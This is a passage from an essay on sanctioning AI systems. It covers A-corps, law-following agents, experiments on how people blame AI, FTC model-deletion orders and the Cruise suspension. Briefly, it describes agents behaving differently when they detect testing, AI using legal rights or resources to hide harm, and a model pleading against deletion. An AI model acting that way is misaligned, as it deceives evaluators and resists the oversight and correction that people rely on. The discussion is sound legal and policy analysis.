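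Making an A-corp pay damages is supposed to influence the agents that manage it because almost any goal requires resources. An agent needs computing power to run, and more of it lets the agent run more copies and reason for longer. If the A-corp owns the computing power and the money, paying damages leaves its managers with less of both. They would have a reason to prevent harm, and to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers trusted the wrong agents would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so a court could sanction an A-corp without working out which copy did what.

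The proposal gives the A-corp assets that a fine can take, but the A-corp can lose only what it has. Suppose it passes its profits to its owner and keeps only 80. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected loss is at most 20, so the offence worth 100 is still profitable. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owner's liability to the money invested, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They note that courts could still pierce the corporate veil if an A-corp had too little capital, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. Requiring each A-corp to hold more than 400 would also allow a fine large enough to deter the offence, though small users might then be unable to afford an A-corp.

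Competition would favour A-corps that keep their resources, but an A-corp could do that by avoiding detection as well as by obeying the law. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make such businesses easier to trace, and that governments could require their use as a condition of access to American markets or computing power. Nobody has tested either prediction, since A-corps do not exist.

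Two of the three authors, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, have argued elsewhere for giving AI systems rights under private law, which covers property, contracts and compensation. According to Kolt, they expect such rights to encourage trade and production and to make humans safer. The rights matter for deterrence because they would give an AI system something to forfeit, since it could lose its property and profitable contracts by breaking the law.

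Kolt warns that giving AI systems broad legal rights could backfire, because they might use those rights to shape the law for their own benefit, as corporations have. Assets also make a system more capable. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually see an AI system's pursuit of resources as a danger, but they think it also gives the law leverage. Both can be true, because the computing power a court threatens to take away is also what the system could use to do harm or hide it.

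### Obeying the law without a threat

Becker's offender resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him if he breaks it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt contrasts the bad man with people who take what H.L.A. Hart called an "internal point of view". They accept the law as a standard for their own conduct and other people's, and follow it even when nobody is watching.

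An agent designed in this way would have a large advantage over one that only fears penalties, because it would obey the law even if it had no chance of being caught. For an agent that only fears penalties, the penalty needed to deter the offence worth 100 rises from 400 at a 25% chance of detection to 10,000 at 1%, and no penalty works at zero. Kolt adds that an agent that obeys the law for its own sake might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes, some of them beyond human understanding. Threats would not help, because nobody would know there was anything to punish.

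Nerantzi and Sartor also consider a law-following machine, *machina legalis*, in which a separate part rules out illegal actions before the machine compares the rest. They accept that this is feasible but see advantages in the selfish version. The selfish machine needs only one decision-making process, and it can break a contract and pay damages when that leaves everyone better off, as American law generally allows. They also suggest a hybrid that would never commit the most serious crimes, such as homicide, but would count a heavy penalty against lesser offences without ruling them out. That seems sensible, because a mistaken estimate of the chance of detection matters much more when the offence is homicide.

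Designing such an agent is also difficult because much of the law depends on ideas such as a "reasonable person" or a "guilty mind", which someone would have to translate for machines. Billions of small decisions could also each be legal and still cause serious harm together. Kolt reports that simply telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. But when he wrote in early 2026, the document that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models did not include obeying the law among its "hard constraints".

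Developers would also need to tell whether they had succeeded. AI agents often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so an agent that obeys only when it expects to be caught could pass the same tests as one that accepts the law as a duty.

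## Surveys and experiments on whom people blame

Scholars who argue about punishing machines often rely on guesses about ordinary people. Mulligan expects victims to benefit from seeing a robot punished, while Bryson and her colleagues expect owners to avoid responsibility if the law treats their machines as persons. Researchers have tested some of these guesses with surveys, mock juries and games played for real money.

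People can want to punish an AI system without blaming its owner any less, and punishing it may not satisfy them, so the results are easy to misread. If an AI agent deletes a firm's files, for example, the manager may want the model destroyed, hold the supplier just as responsible as before, and feel no better once the model is gone.

### Wanting to punish the AI

For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues recruited 3,315 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one short story, set in medicine or war, in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm. The actor was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants then rated how responsible the actor was, how aware it was of what it was doing, and how much it should be punished.

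These questions had four possible answers, apparently scored from 0 to 3. The average wish to punish was 1.42 for AI systems and robots, compared with 2.41 for humans. Participants considered the machines moderately responsible (1.48, compared with 2.34 for humans) but barely aware of their actions (0.54, compared with 1.92). They disagreed more about punishing machines than about punishing people, and a significant number did not want to punish the machine at all.

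Participants who judged a machine also rated whether punishing it would serve the usual purposes of punishment. They used a five-point scale, apparently from −2 to 2, on which a negative average means that most leaned towards no. They doubted that punishment would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89), but thought the machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for civil and criminal liability. A second survey of 244 people, chosen to match the population, gave similar results.

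Lima and colleagues suggest that people may really want to reform machines by punishing them, but their own data count against this. Participants who thought machines could learn were no keener to punish them (a correlation of −0.02), whereas those who expected punishment to deter the machine were somewhat keener (0.34). People may instead hope to deter or teach other humans, a possibility Lima and colleagues also raise. The survey asked only about deterring the machine itself, so its low score for deterrence doesn't measure whether people expect a sanction to make developers more careful.

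People may also punish a machine without blaming it. Lee, de Kort and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, but Not Blame Robots*, showed online participants videos of a robot that admitted doing wrong. Some were willing to punish it, and their willingness was related more to the robot's apparent lack of emotion than to its apparent ability to act for itself. Participants in a laboratory, however, did not want to blame or punish the robot. Choosing a penalty may be easier online than with the robot nearby, so online surveys could overstate how punitive people are.

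People's behaviour suggests that surveys could understate their wish to punish machines. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes a 2004 experiment in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would receive less, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. After a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with the crash.

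### Does delegating to a machine reduce punishment?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied how people treat a human who has relied on a machine. In 2019 they tested 149 participants, whose average age was 23, in a laboratory at a German university. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers or delegate. One group of 76 could delegate to another participant, and the other 73 to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

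The experimenters' software picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third participant earned extra money only if that answer was correct. This participant could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4). Participants set these amounts before learning what the decision-maker had done or whether it had succeeded, so they were responding to a possible loss.

After a failure, participants in the algorithm group gave an average of 12.96 units to someone who had delegated and 8.53 to someone who had used their own answers. The difference, worth about 44 cents, was statistically significant (p = 0.041). In the group that could delegate to a person, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, which did not differ significantly. Neither group treated delegators significantly differently after a success.

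It is less certain that people who delegated to the algorithm fared better than those who delegated to a human. The averages point that way (12.96 against 8.26), but Feier and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. The groups were so small, and individual answers varied so widely, that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. All four averages were also rewards, so the delegators received a larger bonus after a failure, not a smaller fine.

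The participants did not seem to expect this leniency. In the algorithm group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. A company with lawyers and public relations staff might notice the advantage sooner. Because nobody in the experiment could punish the algorithm, the experiment shows at most that people punish someone less for relying on a machine, not that they blame the machine instead.

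### Seeing a mind in the AI

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more, and the humans involved less, when the AI seems to have a mind. She ran three studies with online participants in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

The stories drew on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In Study 1, participants rated the AI's mental capacities, such as planning and feeling emotions, and then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. In the other two studies, Joo gave some participants a more human description of the AI. For example, a system for allocating vaccines was described as a tall thirty-year-old named Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants in Study 2 rated each party separately from 1 to 7, so they could blame everyone heavily. In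 Study 3, participants again divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties.

| Study | How participants assigned blame | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (180 people) | Shares of 100% | 3.81 points higher for each extra point of perceived mind (f² = 0.12) | 2.95 points lower (f² = 0.04) |
| 2 (163 people) | Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 3.03 with the human description, 2.36 without (f² = 0.03) | 6.04 with, 5.63 without (not significant) |
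| 3 (101 people) | Shares of 100% | 10.20% with, 5.82% without (d = 0.35) | 23.20% with, 29.46% without (d = −0.34) |

The figures in brackets are effect sizes, and they are modest. By convention, an f² of 0.02 is small and 0.15 is medium. A d of 0.35 means the two averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation. Study 3 used one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, and neither of its results in the table would be significant under the usual two-sided test.

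The AI received more blame in all three studies, but the company received less only when the shares had to total 100%. In that format, anything added to the AI's share must come from someone else's. When participants could rate each party freely, a more human AI did not reduce blame for the company, whose average rating rose slightly. The shares are still informative because participants could have taken the difference from the programmer. In Study 3 they took it from the company, whose share fell by 6.3 points while the AI's rose by 4.4.

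### Who else gets the blame

Several experiments have found that people are more lenient when an algorithm is involved. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that consumers penalise a brand less for an algorithm's error than for the same kind of error by a person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports that describing an AI as an agent leads people to hold the company that made it less responsible for its mistakes. Experience with AI made people less likely to see the system as human when they read such language, but they still held the company less responsible. A press release saying that "the model decided" may therefore reduce the blame a company receives, even from people who are familiar with AI.

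People may be lenient towards a company without shifting its blame to the AI. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* attributes the weaker outrage to people's belief that machines have no motive to be prejudiced. If that is right, people see the discrimination as less wicked and assign less blame overall.

People may also excuse a human because the human did less. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 as AI involvement increased, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. But the human in the high-involvement version also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene. A judge might reasonably reach the same view on the same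 facts, so this is weak evidence of scapegoating.

In other studies, AI involvement did not reduce the blame placed on humans, and sometimes increased it. When Lima and colleagues described a machine as autonomous, participants wanted more punishment for the machine and for the people and companies connected with it, except its supervisor. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* cites experiments in which people blamed judges more for a mistaken sentence when the judges had used AI advice. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often named developers and institutions.

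Blame can also shift from one human to another. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. This suggests that a company worried about its reputation may benefit more from blaming its customers than from blaming its model.

Question wording probably explains some of the disagreement. The experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership* never found people blaming property more than its owner, but they always asked about both. The paper notes that participants might blame either one more if asked about it alone. A survey may therefore find a strong wish to blame the AI if it asks only about the AI, and a much weaker one if it also lists the company.

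### Mock jurors and the AI's share

American jurors often have to divide fault into percentages, so shares that total 100% are realistic in a lawsuit. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. After some training in negligence law, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it.

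About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so more often in the manuscript and data cases, where the company had also contributed to the harm, so they still blamed the AI when they had reason to blame the company. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data without asking and saw no separate reason to blame the company. Another said the AI was at fault only within limits the company had set.

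Three jurors initially divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way, with 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, one juror moved the AI's share to the company. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion, which left the company with 47%. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

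Such choices affect compensation. If the author had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the author's own share of fault, the author would receive $90,000 under the first juror's figures and $75,000 under the third juror's. Assigning a larger share to the user can also reduce what the victim collects, because users usually have less money than companies.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 97 answers that had given the AI some fault. In 73% of them, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes cases in which a juror simply raised everyone else's share in proportion. Allowing for this scaling reduces it to 27%, which is the better estimate of how often jurors actively favoured the company. Even 27% may be too high, because some jurors might have changed their figures anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the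 AI still on the list.

Removing the AI often did not return its share of the blame to the company. Displacement is usually feared because it protects the company, but blaming an AI may also protect careless users and victims. Refusing to blame the AI therefore does not guarantee that people will blame the company instead.

Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more, but Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such link (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12, neither significant). Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems jurors use in daily life, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story. People's views of chatbots in general may not reliably predict how they will judge a particular system.

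### Being satisfied by the sanction

Few studies have measured how people feel after a machine is punished. Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people punish machines for wrongdoing but feel a weaker sense of justice afterwards than when they punish a human. Only some of these findings recurred in their later studies. They tested two explanations, both of which make a machine a poor target: that punishment is meant to communicate with the offender, and that it is meant to make the offender suffer.

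The comparison with punishing a human leaves out the question most relevant to a court. When no human deserves punishment, the alternative to punishing the AI may be to punish nobody. A sanction that satisfies people less than a prison sentence might still satisfy them more than no punishment, though perhaps less than compensation or an apology from the company.

Ungless and colleagues use the term "satisfaction gap" for a possible mismatch between what the law does about an AI's harm and what the public wants. They ask whether people regard deletion as punishment, since smashing a car feels more like punishment than erasing one copy of a program. Researchers have sometimes assumed that destruction counts as punishment. One earlier study of self-driving cars measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer should be "punished" and the car "destroyed", as if these were equivalent.

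Punishing the developer may not satisfy people harmed by an AI system. Mulligan doubts that victims can choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. But Scientific American's *Misdirected Vengeance Can Still Feel Just* describes experiments in which people who took revenge on a substitute felt more satisfied if the substitute had close ties to the wrongdoer. The substitutes were people, so the result may not extend to machines. If it does, punishing a company closely identified with its model would satisfy victims more than punishing a distant supplier of the model's training data.

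Satisfaction could turn into discomfort if the machine seems to suffer. Ungless and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people hesitated to switch off a robot only when it objected and said it was afraid of the dark. A model that pleaded in court not to be deleted might win sympathy that its victims would resent.

### Blame after a sanction

None of these experiments tested whether a sanction displaces blame, meaning that people hold a company less responsible because a court has already punished its AI. They varied who caused the harm, how human the AI seemed or whether it could share the fault, but no participant judged the people behind a model after learning that a court had ordered its deletion. Lima and colleagues proposed studying the reverse, whether punishing the manufacturer makes people less eager to punish the AI. Ungless and colleagues list as an open question whether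 blame is a "zero-sum game", in which more blame for the AI means less for its developers.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same story with one of four endings, in which the court deletes the model, fines the company, does both or does neither. Participants would rate, on separate scales, how much they blame the company, what further penalty it deserves and how satisfied they are. If deletion lowered the company's blame, researchers could add a version in which the judge explains that the order does not excuse the company, to see whether this warning is enough to prevent the effect.

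The participants should also be people familiar with current AI. Those in the studies by Feier, Lima and Joo answered between 2019 and 2022, when few of them could have given an AI agent a day's work. Familiarity might make an agent seem more like a colleague who deserves blame, or it might make the company's choices about instructions and permissions easier to see. The jurors in the 2026 study had more experience with AI, but they worked alone and online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

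One danger of deleting a model is that everyone stops investigating before they find out what the company did. Experiments that use written stories cannot test this, even with better sampling, because the stories give participants that information. To study it, an experiment would have to withhold the evidence against the company and let participants decide, once the model was gone, whether to pay for an inquiry.

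## Orders to delete models

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete improperly obtained data and any models they built from it, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. These cases show what happened to some of the people behind the deleted models, something the blame experiments did not test.

### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

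Cambridge Analytica profiled voters for American political campaigns. It worked with Aleksandr Kogan, an academic whose Facebook app collected profile data from people who took paid surveys, as the commissioner Noah Phillips recounts in *Opinion of the Commission* (2019). At first, half of them refused to share their profiles. Kogan and the company then added a promise that the app would not download names or "any other identifiable information". The app still collected their Facebook user IDs, along with data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted people's personalities from the pages they had liked, and the company matched the results to voter records.

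The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the Facebook data and any work product that came from it "in whole or in part", including "any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days after the order took effect to delete this material, and thirty to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, but it was not fined.

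The order could hardly deter Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy eighteen months earlier and never answered the complaint. But in July 2019 the FTC also announced settlements with Kogan and the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, that required both men to delete the data and related work product and barred them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. In a related case, Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for deceiving its users about their privacy.

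Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. According to the FTC, it switched on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off, and kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. It also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave Everalbum thirty days to delete the photos from closed accounts and ninety days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. The FTC named no individual as a respondent, but the order bound officers and employees who knew about it, and managers had to acknowledge receipt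 in writing.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to give up "the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. He called this a "course correction" because commissioners had previously let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* cites as an example an earlier settlement with Google and YouTube over children's data, which did not require them to give up any algorithms.

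### Later FTC orders

In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The companies had allegedly collected children's information without proper notice to parents or their consent, and kept it too long. The order, quoted in the law firm Wiley's newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), gave them ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly from the children's data, and to swear that they had done so. They also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc. Agree*.

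The legal scholar Christina Lee notes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) that the FTC had not alleged that WW trained any model on the data. WW may therefore have had no model to delete. The deletion clause had become a standard term that the agency could include in case such a model existed.

Two orders in 2023 used similar definitions. Edmodo, an online education company, allegedly used children's data without parents' knowledge or consent. Ring, which makes home security cameras, allegedly gave hundreds of employees and contractors access to customers' videos, including recordings from bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had to delete recordings and face data from before March 2018, along with any models developed from them. The orders also included a civil penalty against Edmodo and a monetary judgment against Ring.

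In December 2023 the FTC went further in a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced many false matches. Staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an image described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and an employee searched an eleven-year-old girl. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used the technology, and did not allege that it had collected the images illegally. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same.

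Lee lists three more settlements with deletion terms, reached in 2024 with the data broker X-Mode, the antivirus company Avast and the telehealth company Cerebral. In 2022 the FTC invited comments on writing the remedy into a regulation. Without a regulation, its use depends on how the commissioners vote in each case, and Chopra's "course correction" shows that their approach can change. Outside the agency, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), written for courts, litigators and policymakers, also recommends deletion and disgorgement among its remedies for harms from social media and chatbots.

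### Why delete the model as well as the data?

A company that deletes unlawfully collected photos but keeps the model it trained on them still has most of what it wanted. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, another commissioner at the time, argued that such a company should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it.

The idea of ordering a company to delete a model comes from ordinary disgorgement, which takes a wrongdoer's gains even when they exceed the victim's loss. Lee gives the example of an employee who embezzles $100,000 and buys a property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property. Criminal courts apply a similar principle when they exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. The police lose the use of the evidence, but nobody else receives it. Deleting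 a model likewise takes it away from the company but gives nothing to the people whose data the company took.

The exclusionary rule and the FTC's deletion orders both depend on tracing a gain to the wrongdoing that produced it. Prosecutors can still use evidence if the police also obtained it lawfully from another source or would inevitably have found it. The FTC's orders contain no such exceptions, and a company must delete any model it developed using any of the improperly obtained data.

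The FTC's legal authority to order deletion is not entirely secure. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use one of its main powers to make companies hand over past profits. *The Deletion Remedy* (Daniel Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that deletion is allowed because it controls a company's future behaviour and involves no money, and that it is therefore not true disgorgement. The companies in these cases did not test the point, since all except Cambridge Analytica settled, and Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself.

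### Privacy regulators and copyright claims

Other authorities have begun ordering companies to delete models. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that KakaoPay and Apple Pay had transferred the personal information of about 40 million KakaoPay users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the information to build a model that predicted whether a customer would have enough money to pay. The regulator fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model, which took away the benefit Alipay had gained from the data.

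The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that these authorities could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. Whether they should do so depends on the circumstances of the case.

Requests in American courts have had less success. Texas sued Meta in 2022 for running face recognition on users' photos without consent and asked the court to order the destruction of any neural network trained on the results. The case ended in a settlement that did not include deletion.

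Copyright law gives judges clearer authority than the FTC has. A federal statute lets a court order the destruction of "articles by means of which" someone can make unlawful copies. A model that can reproduce a novel almost word for word might fit that description, but the argument is weaker for a model that was trained on the novel but can't reproduce it. Several writers and artists have asked courts to destroy generative models trained on their work. In *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. In a September 2025 Jotwell review of his later article and Lee's, the law professor Margot Kaminski reported that model deletion had barely entered litigation.

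### When the model was built lawfully

The Everalbum order was based on how the company made its models, so the same reasoning would have applied if they had worked perfectly and harmed nobody. That reasoning does not justify deleting a lawfully built model that later caused an accident.

Lee argues, in an article still forthcoming in August 2026, that algorithmic disgorgement has become two remedies that work the same way. Data-based disgorgement removes the benefit of unlawful data. Use-based disgorgement is closer to a product recall, because it removes a model whose use causes harm, however the model was made. A regulator can recall a dangerous product without showing that the manufacturer did anything wrong, but needs evidence of a recurring defect.

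A mother who blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for her son's suicide asked for deletion of its models, alleging that the company had exploited her son's data to train them and that the chatbot was dangerous in foreseeable use. A court would have to examine the training records to decide the first claim and the chatbot's behavior with teenagers to decide the second.

Deletion can be appropriate for a lawfully built model if the harm is inseparable from the model's purpose. Amazon once developed a program to screen job applications and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected for particular words but could not be sure that the program would not discriminate in other ways, so the company abandoned it. The program's only likely use, screening applicants, would probably have been unlawful.

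Rite Aid is a harder case because some of its conduct would have been objectionable even if its face recognition had been perfectly accurate and unbiased. The company installed the system mostly in areas where white people were not the largest group, although most of its shops were elsewhere, and employees took more drastic action than the system recommended. Deleting a model would not have changed either decision. The FTC's order also did not cover the model that produced the false matches, unless someone had trained it further on Rite Aid's images. The five-year ban and the rules on how Rite Aid could use other biometric systems addressed its conduct more directly.

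Kaminski finds the distinction between the two remedies convincing and values the comparison with recalls, which range from warning labels and minor repairs to a halt in production. If a lawfully built model causes harm, a regulator could similarly begin by restricting its use, which fits Lemley and Casey's view of deletion as a last resort. Frazier and Lee (2026), an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discusses alternatives including injunctions, output filtering, further training and machine unlearning.

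### When only a little of the data is unlawful

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a model trained on any unlawful data must be deleted entirely. That is reasonable if the model would be worth little without the data, but much less so for a large language model trained on a vast collection of text, of which only a tiny part may be unlawful.

The amount of data is a poor guide to its importance to a model. Lee compares Shakespeare's plays with the legal questions used to train CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Without Shakespeare, GPT-4 would be almost as useful to most people. CoCounsel's developers trained it further on about 30,000 legal questions, a tiny amount compared with GPT-4's original training data, but those questions probably account for much of its value to lawyers. Deleting CoCounsel might therefore be justified if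 using the questions had been unlawful, whereas deleting GPT-4 for unlawful use of Shakespeare would take far more from OpenAI than it had gained from the plays.

Wilf-Townsend wants courts to ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if the share is small, he would allow deletion in some cases after weighing the defendant's culpability, the hardship to each side and the alternatives. Kaminski objects that this would bring back the problem of valuation. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on a loss of privacy, and working out how much each part of the training data contributed could be just as difficult.

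Some offenders escape detection, so deterrence is a reason to take more than the unlawful gain, but deleting the model can take far too much. Suppose a model is worth $100 million, of which unlawfully collected photos contributed $100,000. If the authorities catch one such offence in a hundred, the developer's expected loss from deletion is $1 million, ten times the gain. If they catch half, it is $50 million, five hundred times the gain. The penalty depends on the value of the model rather than the seriousness of the offence, a problem that deodands also had.

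A developer who knows that the photos are unlawful can easily avoid this risk by leaving them out. A developer who bought them from a supplier that lied about having consent may have had no warning. The developer then loses a $100 million model, while the supplier loses nothing because it has no model. This is one of Lee's main objections, and it applies to Rite Aid too. Rite Aid was not in the business of developing models, so an order to delete them probably cost it very little.

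Kaminski thinks both articles give too little weight to the FTC's institutional reasons for ordering deletion. The agency used the remedy more often after the Supreme Court limited its power to recover money, and Chopra and Slaughter may have been developing it as a replacement for that power. That helps explain why the FTC chose deletion, and the threat of it could also make companies more willing to settle. But the lack of a suitable fine does not make deletion fair to a company that would have deserved only a small one.

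### Users and derived models

Deleting a model also disables other firms' products that rely on it, as with the hospital that shared a model with the debt collector. Lee's example is a language model that powers both a biased recruitment tool and a harmless email summariser. A carmaker can limit a recall to the cars that contain a faulty part, but deleting this model would disable both programs because they use the same weights.

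Lee accepts that deletion may still be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm very large. In other cases, a court could limit the damage by giving customers time to move to another model, though the developer would keep earning money from the unlawful one in the meantime. The court could require the developer to hold that income for the people whose data it used.

The FTC's definitions leave some doubt about whether deletion orders cover models derived from a deleted one. A new model that starts from the old weights has almost certainly been developed "in part" from the original data. A new model trained on the old one's answers never receives that data directly. The Cambridge Analytica order covers anything that "originated" from the data, which seems broad enough to include such a model. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" biometric information, so a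 company could argue that it excludes a model trained on answers that contain no such information. Without a clear rule, a developer could delete a model and keep much of its ability in a successor.

Deletion orders are even harder to apply to models held by other companies. Rite Aid had to instruct recipients of its images to delete any models made from them, but those recipients had not signed the settlement. Lee thinks it is unclear what would happen if they refused, though the FTC might be able to bring a separate case against them.

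### Did anyone check?

These orders rely mainly on a sworn statement that the model has been deleted. An executive who lies in that statement risks prosecution for perjury, which gives a stronger incentive to be truthful than an ordinary promise would. The FTC could also demand records from Everalbum, interview staff who agreed to talk and send investigators posing as customers. But neither the Everalbum order nor the Cambridge Analytica order required an independent expert to search for surviving copies.

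Facebook had already found that a company's assurance may be unreliable. After press reports in December 2015, it demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and an affiliated company certified that they had, but according to Phillips, other people or organisations still had the data when the FTC decided the case in 2019.

The best public evidence of compliance is a 2022 report by Everalbum, which had by then changed its name to Paravision. The FTC had agreed to publish the report because of public interest in the deletion, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. Paravision wrote that it had submitted the required statements on time and had not trained the technology it was selling on data from Ever. It did not describe how it had searched for copies or mention any outside inspection.

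Paravision's report is also the closest thing to evidence about deterrence, and it is mixed. The company, which had used customers' photos, described training its models only on public datasets, images from consenting employees and images bought from suppliers who were contractually bound to obtain consent. But it had closed the Ever app in September 2020, months before the order, and had also faced a class action over the same photos, which it settled in February 2021, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. The order, the app's closure or the lawsuit could have caused the change. Paravision was still in business a year after the order and described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world, so losing the old models had not ruined it.

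No one knows whether the orders made other companies more careful. The FTC's cases include only companies that it caught, and nobody has compared how developers collected data before and after the first orders. An increase in orders could mean that companies were ignoring the threat or that the agency was investigating more.

In the Cambridge Analytica case, Nix and Kogan accepted orders of their own in addition to the deletion requirement. WW had to pay a fine as well as delete its models. Everalbum paid no fine and made no admission, and no named individual faced consequences. Of these cases, Everalbum's comes closest to sanctioning the system instead of people, though a fine may not have been available and the public complaint did describe what the company had done. The order also let Everalbum keep evidence needed in other legal proceedings if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why.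 A clause like this allows a court to order a model deleted while preserving evidence against the people who built it.

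## Orders to suspend or withdraw AI systems

The FTC's deletion orders often came years after a company collected the data. An authority that only suspends a system can act much faster, because it can reverse its decision later. In June 2026 the US government stopped two Anthropic models three days after their release.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a human driver.

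The DMV considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The suspension was therefore both a precaution against the cars and a sanction for what the company's staff had allegedly done. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, which could address the safety problem but not the alleged misrepresentation.

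The DMV set no end date for the suspension and told Cruise what it had to do before the permits could be restored. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. It had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

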